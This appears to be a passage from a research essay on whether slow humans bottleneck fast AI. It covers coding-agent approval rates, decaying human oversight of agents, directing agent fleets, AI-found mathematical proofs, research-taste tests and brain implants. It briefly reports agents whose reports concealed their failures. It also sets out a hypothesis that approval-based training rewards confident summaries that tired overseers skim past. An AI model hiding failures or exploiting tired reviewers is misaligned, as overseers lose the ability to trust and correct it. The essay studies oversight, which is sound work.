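Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who use all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

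| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as a person reviewing and joining the pieces. Their estimates imply that extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort. Suppose that 1 per cent more code initially raises the next stage's output by half a per cent. In their model, doubling the code then raises that output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26 per cent, a limit that remains as long as any later stage needs a human.

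These ceilings are probably too low, because the calculation holds human effort at each stage fixed. A developer who no longer types code can spend the time reviewing it. Counting releases is also a crude way to measure output, since a team that puts twice as many improvements into its monthly release produces more software but the same number of releases. Some of the drop from 180 to 30 per cent may therefore reflect how developers package their work.

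Neither study measures testing separately from review. Automated tests can run on more computers without waiting for anyone, but someone has to decide what the program should do before a test can check it. That decision may be hardest for old programs. At the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, though the 12 per cent increase could be due to chance. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

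Demand seems to limit consumer apps more than human review does. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. Either way, a firm whose apps nobody opens would gain little by removing its reviewers, because it would still have to wait for customers.

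There is good evidence that review is the bottleneck inside one company with plenty of work for its developers, but much weaker evidence that this holds for software as a whole.

### How developers leave the loop

When developers stop approving a software agent's actions, it is mostly because they choose to, by changing a setting. The best data come from the AI company Anthropic and cover its coding agent Claude Code, which by default asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

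Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93 per cent of the requests if that many were sensible. Radiologists' growing agreement with their AI was hard to interpret for the same reason. To show that users are careless, we would need to know how often they approve harmful requests.

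Users can also let an agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had used it about 750 times. Anthropic has since added an option to have an AI model make the approval decisions instead of the user.

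Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have switched off approval requests can object only by interrupting, so some of the increase would occur even if they watched less closely. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differ from the beginners who give up.

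Most unattended work was short, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures measure how long users let agents work alone in one product almost a year ago, and agents can probably work alone for much longer.

When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product improved over the same months, which gave staff good reason to intervene less, so the drop doesn't show that the extra interventions in August were useless.

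The reasons for stopping indicate that people in this sample were more useful for supplying information and making decisions than for guarding against unwanted actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Only 11 per cent of these stops were to get approval for an action.

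Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. Each message from a user set off about ten actions by the agent, with an average of 12 for experts and five for novices. After adjustment for the kind and value of the task, 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above.

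An expert therefore contributes something that a novice does not. We can't tell from this comparison whether an expert improves on the agent alone, because a human gave instructions in every session. A language model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so being articulate may have raised a user's ratings on both.

The last step is to check only the finished result, or nothing at all. Whether this makes sense depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a developer who costs $60 an hour, or $10, and in one change out of 200 the reviewer catches a fault that all the automated checks missed. Each catch then costs $2,000, which is worth paying for code that handles payments but not for code that sets the colour of a button. If better agents reduce such faults to one in 2,000 changes, each catch costs $20,000, and less code is worth reviewing.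 This can continue until people review very little, even if nobody decides to remove them from programming.

### The ironies of automation

Licklider noticed in 1960 that some operators of automated systems were left with whatever engineers had failed to automate. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a bad position for a supervisor. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and knows about what is going on. The operator is then poorly prepared to take over in the rare emergencies when a person is most needed.

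Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for approval, so the user tires and starts taking shortcuts. In research they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, adds to the problem. The user also writes less code, and so loses the knowledge needed to recognise a bad change.

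If they are right, the human's position is weaker than Yampolskiy assumed, because the person gets worse at the job instead of staying the same.

They add that the AI may learn from the decline. Developers often train models on human approval. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary that an alert one would have questioned. If the developer counts that approval as success, training will favour such summaries, which make the next user even less careful. This is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

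The evidence for a decline in human skill and attention is mixed. Research on older kinds of automation supports it. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on developers' own reports of boredom and distance from their code, and on results from other activities, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with a chatbot is not much like supervising an agent. The finding that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often also fits poorly with a simple decline in attention, although it does not measure skill.

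Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction. Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Fewer decisions. The agent may do harmless things freely and presents related changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- Monitoring. The employer checks whether people spend less time on reviews while approving as much as ever, and plants known errors to see who catches them.
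- Practice. People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Rest. They take compulsory breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts.
- Better roles. The overseer knows the subject, does not profit from approval and has no target for the volume of work.

Most of these come from research on automation and human–computer interaction, and a few are new proposals. Mitchell and colleagues call for experiments to test them with agents, and acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Results from medicine are only partly encouraging. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's had no visible benefit in Everett and colleagues' trial, but traffic-light warnings helped the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

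Planted errors seem the most useful of the remedies, because they measure what the reviewer adds. If an employer hides 20 faults among a month's changes and a reviewer finds four, the reviewer is probably missing most of the real ones too. The employer can then give the reviewer a rest, retrain them or stop treating the review as a safeguard. But someone has to make the planted faults realistic, and as real faults become rare, the planted ones may be almost the only faults a reviewer sees.

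Friction, breaks and unassisted practice all take time. In the 100-hour project, a careful procedure that doubled the human part from 10 hours to 20 would raise the total from 10.1 hours to about 20 once the AI was 1,000 times faster. The procedure would make the human more useful, but it would also make it harder to beat a competitor who skipped it. Reducing the number of decisions, by contrast, saves human time and may improve the attention each decision gets. I expect companies to adopt that remedy willingly and the others mainly where errors are expensive or the law requires human oversight.

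Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and that preference training relies on the same human judgement that is declining. That is a good reason to keep overseers now, but it doesn't show that people can do the job. The paper's own evidence suggests that many can't do it well.

### Directing many agents

A more hopeful reply is that people don't have to approve every step. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes a developer who starts with one agent, moves on to several that work separately, and finally sets up an orchestrator, a program that assigns them jobs from a list. The developer then steps in only when something fails, which Osmani calls "management by exception".

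In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any single model. People would have to learn to orchestrate, govern and live within networks of agents and other people. In such a network, a human would have no single superior partner to keep up with, and the slowest member would not necessarily delay all the others.

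But the same essay undermines the idea that the person at the top has a secure place. Neely (2026) reports in *Agent networks* that, according to the essay, performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a group fills a role. That should apply to the role of director as well. Neely, who advises companies on governing AI, agrees about the quality of the output but objects that a named person must still own the system and answer for it. That responsibility gives the owner a reason to stay in charge, but it does not help the owner understand what the agents are doing.

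Faster agents reduce the number that one person can direct with understanding, unless each agent takes on larger jobs or the person looks at less of what it did. Suppose an agent works alone for 45 minutes, and the person then needs five minutes to check the result and set the next task. The person can attend to nine other agents during those 45 minutes, so the limit is ten. If the agents do the same jobs ten times faster, each works for only 4.5 minutes. The person still needs five minutes per job, and so cannot keep even two agents fully busy.

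Larger jobs help only if checking them doesn't take proportionally longer. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and code is slower to read than prose. The median turn in Anthropic's earlier study lasted 45 seconds. The comparison is inexact because the average and the median come from different samples, but someone who read everything would struggle to keep up with one agent. A person who directs ten works from summaries, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed their failures.

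*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the closest thing to field evidence. It examined code for AI research and development that 224 organisations had published on GitHub. Among pull requests with no visible AI involvement, about 80 per cent were reviewed by someone other than the author. For "fleet operators", the study's term for people who run many agents, the rate was below 30 per cent.

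Agents probably account for only part of that gap. Fleet operators' review rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they used such tools, so these people or their projects already had less review than most. The study also counted reviews by colleagues, which do not measure the operator's own understanding. Among contributors in general, the gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared when *Comprehension Audits* weighted each contributor equally, so heavy users seem to account for the decline.

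A direct test would give developers two, four, eight or sixteen agents, hide faults in the agents' work, and then ask each developer to explain what had changed and why. The limit would be the number of agents at which developers began to miss faults and give wrong explanations. It would differ between people and kinds of work. Ten agents fixing spelling mistakes would surely be easier to follow than two redesigning a database.

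A director may not need to understand every change, since people already make most of the planning decisions and few of the others. If the person in the 100-hour project keeps only one hour of planning and hands the other nine hours of work to the AI, an AI 1,000 times faster would cut the project to 1.1 hours instead of 10.1. Removing the person entirely would still make the project 11 times faster, so even one hour of planning becomes the bottleneck when the AI is fast enough.

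The person can avoid this delay by planning ahead, just as the builders of forecasting bots finish their work before the questions arrive. A standing instruction to repair whatever faults customers report could cover thousands of jobs without delaying any of them. But it leaves the agents to decide what counts as a fault, which repair is acceptable and when to ask the person, and they make more of those decisions the longer the instruction stands.

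## Mathematics and AI research: choosing questions and checking answers

A person who gives agents a standing instruction still decides what they should work on and judges the results. One hope is that humans will keep these two tasks in research, however good AI becomes at the work in between. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes machines that form hypotheses and run their own experiments, but he says human scientists are still better at identifying "questions that are important rather than merely tractable". Mathematics is a good test of this hope because AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026 and the people involved described who did what.

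### Who did what in the recent proofs

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists built a theory on the assumption that it couldn't be done. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). They credit Anthropic's model Claude with discovering the algorithm, which they then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend.

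Both problems can be solved by multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product matter. Older methods calculated either the wanted entries one by one or the whole product. The new algorithm starts from a 1982 method for the whole product and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other algebraic identities, and failed. The result also depends on earlier human work showing how to convert one problem into another, most of it done to argue that the problems were hard.

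Experts kept contributing. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of five or any larger odd number of terms.

People contributed less to the core of another result from the same month. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's preprint *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

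Anthropic gives a fuller account of an earlier result, a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 more agents. Anthropic says his other messages were mostly along the lines of "keep going". These messages seem to have helped, since Claude had doubted that it could make progress, but a simple program could have sent them. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the result.

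The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in September was a different kind of job, because people had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Anthropic's agents rewrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. They followed a 1995 exposition of the original argument, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. Dozens of agents wrote the Lean proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). A developer directing that many agents would struggle to know whether their work was sound, but Lean rejected every faulty step, so the researcher did not have to read the whole proof.

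The best case for an expert partner is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. Claude then outpaced him, using techniques outside his expertise, and he published the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

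| Result | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta function bound | Asked for an attempt, encouraged it, examined the result | Chose the approach, found the bound, tested it |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Proved the theorem in the 1990s, directed the agents | Rewrote the proof so that software could check it |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Linked the problems beforehand, simplified and extended the algorithm afterwards | Found the algorithm, checked the main results in Lean |
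| Core algorithm for 3-SAT | Nothing | Found it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Steered the search for months | Supplied much of the technique, helped write the Lean proof |

In most of these cases, people contributed before the search began or after it ended, so the AI did not have to wait for them. Alpöge is the exception, and nobody knows how much he added. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls him exceptionally adept at this kind of work but can't say how much of his success is due to skill and how much to better models and more computing power. Anthropic could test this by running the same model on other open problems with and without an expert to steer it, using the same amount of computing each time.

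AI also sometimes supplies an idea and humans work out the rest. In an early stage of work on *Preprocessed 3SUM* (2026), ChatGPT suggested the general approach to one part of the problem, and the human authors then developed the remaining tools and the full algorithm without AI.

### Choosing problems and judging ideas

People chose the problem in several of these cases. Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July after Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested that Alpöge look at it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. But choosing a famous conjecture takes little judgement, since anyone can find a list of them. King has a different skill in mind, picking the one promising question out of thousands of obscure ones.

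Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI agents read the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. On average, the agents' ideas matched the human papers only 18 per cent as well as those papers matched one another, and writing more proposals barely improved the match.

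The agents took up much the same tasks and methods as people did but seldom arrived at the same concrete approach, so the gap was largest in deciding how to attack a problem. This is unexpected if people's main advantage is choosing the problem. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because approaches are more specific than problems, and human papers also share approaches with each other less often than they share problems.

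Matching what people did next is a doubtful measure of quality. When 11 experienced reviewers judged a sample of proposals and papers without being told which were which, the model that had matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, got the lowest ratings. The reviewers' scores are therefore better evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, the reviewers gave the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the human papers 71. The proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, so they were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. But the reviewers suspected AI authorship in 86 per cent of their reviews of AI proposals, so the blinding was weak and prejudice may have lowered the scores. The six models were also mostly small or cheap, and much less capable than those that produced the proofs.

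Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, ran a similar test that included a stronger model, Fable 5. They asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77 per cent. With so few pairs, Fable 5's score could be off by about ten points in either direction. The test also treats human preference as the standard, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would be marked wrong when it disagreed with them.

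Choosing a question involves deciding what one wants to know and predicting which questions will be fruitful. People can go on deciding what they want to know however capable machines become, but an AI could overtake them at predicting which questions will be fruitful, as it has at other kinds of prediction. Existing tests suggest that the models tested hadn't done so by the summer of 2026, but these tests can't show what a better-than-human judge of problems would look like.

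### TasteVal

A test can avoid using human opinion as the standard by scoring judgement on its results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark measures the last two abilities with eight new tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The final product of each task is given a numerical score.

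The person or model under test acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and never writes code. A separate AI agent, the Coder, carries them out and reports back. The Coder is always Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't score higher by being a better programmer. Each run can use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours over a period of up to 120 hours. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from another, hidden set.

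Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert finishes with a score of 80 after 40 hours of computing and a model passes 80 after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to matching the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours of computing. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differed enormously between tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including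 salary.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are getting much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their lead over that result is growing more slowly.

The test probably overstates the models' ability, for several reasons. Every task comes with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison was unfair to the model, because the experts had been able to see their scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the models were also worse at deciding whether a result meant anything. Fable 5.1 rarely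 repeated an experiment, whereas the best humans began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

None of the 540 model submissions examined for novelty contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most submissions by the experts and the stronger models combined known methods in a new way.

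TasteVal scores the human alone and the AI alone, but its most important omission for the bottleneck argument is that no expert worked with Opus 5.5, so the results don't show what an expert would add to the model. Someone might improve the model's results by reminding it to repeat its experiments, but a sentence in its instructions might do the same, much as a script could replace a chess player's habit of working through every type of move. The multiplier also counts only the time when the chip is busy, so it leaves out most of the delay a slow partner would cause. A human could think for a day between experiments without penalty unless the 120 hours ran out.

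### Why a weak checker can test a strong solver

Even if AI becomes better at choosing problems and designing experiments, people might still check its answers, because checking can be far easier than finding. A 3-SAT problem with 100 variables and 400 conditions has about 10^30 possible combinations of true and false, but a patient person can check whether one of them satisfies every condition in under an hour. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether such a gap between finding and checking must exist.

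The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows the same gap in a real discovery. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). From any such map one can calculate a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture held that if this is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. One way to refute it is to exhibit a map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place, since no map can send that place back to both. Checking such an example takes only some algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the actual counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

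Some claims have no such short demonstration. For example, checking a single combination of values can't confirm an AI's claim that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, or that it has exactly 5,218. The theory of interactive proofs deals with such cases by having a verifier with limited computing power question a prover with unlimited power, whose answers may be false. In 1992 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method for checking the number of solutions this way.

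The small formula "x or y", for example, has three solutions. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 for every solution and 0 otherwise, so adding its values over all four combinations of x and y gives the number of solutions. The verifier's goal is to confirm the total without doing that addition.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, which should be the original one added up over y = 0 and y = 1. The honest answer is x + 1.
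2. The verifier adds its values at x = 0 and x = 1. They are 1 and 2, which make 3, as claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5, where the polynomial equals 6. The prover must now justify the 6, and sends the original polynomial with x set to 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which make 6.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The last polynomial gives −23. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original, gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, and accepts.

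Now suppose the prover claims four solutions. It needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. But that line meets the true one, x + 1, only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 11 when the true value is 6. Each false claim leads to another, and at the end the verifier checks the last claim by calculating one value itself.

With 100 variables, this takes 100 rounds instead of 10^30 additions. If no variable appears in more than 20 conditions and the verifier picks from 10^31 numbers, a lying prover goes undetected with a probability below one in 10^27. In practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or follow how it found the answer. The original theory assumes the prover has unlimited time. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse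 #SAT* (2026) addresses this assumption for one class of formulas.

Interactive proofs are a serious problem for the claim that a large enough gap in ability makes the weaker partner useless. The verifier can catch a false count even if the prover is a million times smarter. But the verifier only chooses random numbers and does arithmetic, and a computer does both better than a person, so interactive proofs give no reason for a human to do the checking.

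### What the software leaves to people

The Riemann proof was 17 million lines of Lean. At ten lines a minute, one person working full-time would take about 14 years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after one day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the exported proof. Two of those programs have themselves been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

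Only the statement of the theorem relied on human judgement. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody has to decide whether the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Such mistakes are easy to make. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

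Checking the statement of a recent mathematical result can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that doing it badly is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

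Even this task may not stay with humans. Xena points out that the best evidence for Axiom's definitions is that the proof went through, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. An AI can also compare a formal statement with a textbook and explain how they match. Rubinstein (2026) used Claude Code for his own check of the Riemann proof, and the resulting page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the Lean theorems express the intended ones. People remain the authority on what they meant, but they may need help to see whether 5,600 lines of code express it. They can at least do this work in advance, because once experts have agreed on a definition, it can be used in every later proof without another review.

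Outside mathematics, many decisions can't be checked with a proof. A laboratory deciding whether to spend three years on a new kind of battery can ask an AI for reasons and check the calculations and citations behind them. It can't check the decision itself that way, because the answer depends on what the experiments will show and on how much the laboratory values a small chance of a large success. A reviewer who is much weaker than the AI may be unable to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. TasteVal could score research decisions only because each task produced a numerical result a few days later. Weak reviewers therefore lack the protection of proofs in the decisions where people most want to keep a say.

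### When understanding is the goal

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They saw solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

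Whether a mathematician is a bottleneck therefore depends on the goal. If the goal is to produce a theorem, a mathematician who takes five years to follow the proof causes a delay, and a firm in a hurry has every reason to go ahead without them. But if the goal is for the mathematician to understand the theorem, leaving them out would save no time, because those five years are spent reaching that understanding. On the earlier scores, the AI alone would get zero because no human has understood anything, so the human's marginal contribution is the entire result.

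The 3SUM algorithm lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the time at best, so hardly anyone will run it for the speed. Its value lies in the connections it reveals between problems, which is why Alman and Vassilevska Williams call it a success for the field, even though it refuted the field's central assumptions.

Some mathematicians don't put understanding first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cares most that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilisation. A proof that only software has read can serve that purpose. Someone who designs an aircraft or a cipher needs the theorem to be true, but nobody needs to understand why it is. Members of a mathematics department and customers of an engineering firm may therefore disagree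 about whether the same mathematician is a bottleneck.

AI can also do much of the explaining. Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide to the proof with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide relied on 13 hypotheses that it stated but did not prove outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years. Better explanations should shorten that time, but someone will still have to read them and think them through.

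The AI does not need to wait for people to understand its proofs. If it has proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, it can use the result in its next proof, because Lean accepts any verified theorem as a building block. If AI proves theorems faster than people can absorb them, there will be more and more mathematics that is known to be true but that nobody understands. People who value understanding have a reason to work through it, but being slow gives them no power over what the AI proves next.

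## Brain implants and the speed of human thought

If people fall behind AI because they are slow, one remedy would be to speed them up. Several technology entrepreneurs hope to do this with brain–computer interfaces. How much that would help depends on how much of a person's delay comes from communicating rather than thinking.

### The case for a faster link

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks the bottleneck is communication. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2018 that the company's long-term purpose is "a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said, because they are too slow.

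Musk also wants the AI to feel like part of its user. The blogger Tim Urban explained this in a 2017 essay, which niplav quotes. People say "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry", even though a particular part of the brain produces the feeling. Similarly, someone whose AI had solved a problem would think "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an argument with oneself.

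Even if Urban is right about the feeling, the person adds nothing if the AI would have reached the same answer alone. The feeling could also make automation bias worse. A doctor can distrust a recommendation on a screen because it comes from a machine, but would find it much harder to distrust a thought that seemed to be their own. niplav adds that the limbic system is a poor comparison, because it is not a more intelligent partner with different goals.

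Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls the joining of humans and AI "the merge". In a 2017 text quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces.

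*Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for these interfaces, argues that people can control AI from outside for only a few more years and must then connect their values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet wants the interfaces to carry more information between person and machine, and to supply brain signals from which AI could learn what people want. The second use doesn't require the person to keep pace with the AI, so some objections to a faster link don't apply to it.

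### What implants can do today

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, where software translates the activity that accompanies an intended movement into cursor movement.

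The implant has made a big difference to Arbaugh, who previously worked a screen with a stick in his mouth. For now it works much like a mouse, letting him control a computer without his hands, though Vance presents him as the start of a union between human and artificial intelligence.

More than 30 people had received Neuralink implants by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin LINK, a pivotal trial whose results it can use to seek permission to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, may be eligible, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active trial of a system that decodes words from the brain. The system can speak in the voice a patient had before the illness, according to Myle in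 *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*.

Zheng and Meister give speeds for two experimental implants, one that decodes attempted handwriting and one that decodes attempted speech. These results date from 2021 and 2023, so newer devices may well be faster. The table converts all speeds to words of five characters and counts each character as one bit.

| Way of producing English text | Words per minute | Bits per second |
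|---|---|---|
| Handwriting through an implant (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech through an implant (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

The speech implant is a huge improvement for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person would do better with a microphone. For cursor control, the standard of comparison is an ordinary mouse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people achieved between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with Brainfingers, an interface that requires no surgery. Hitting a smaller or more distant target counts for more bits.

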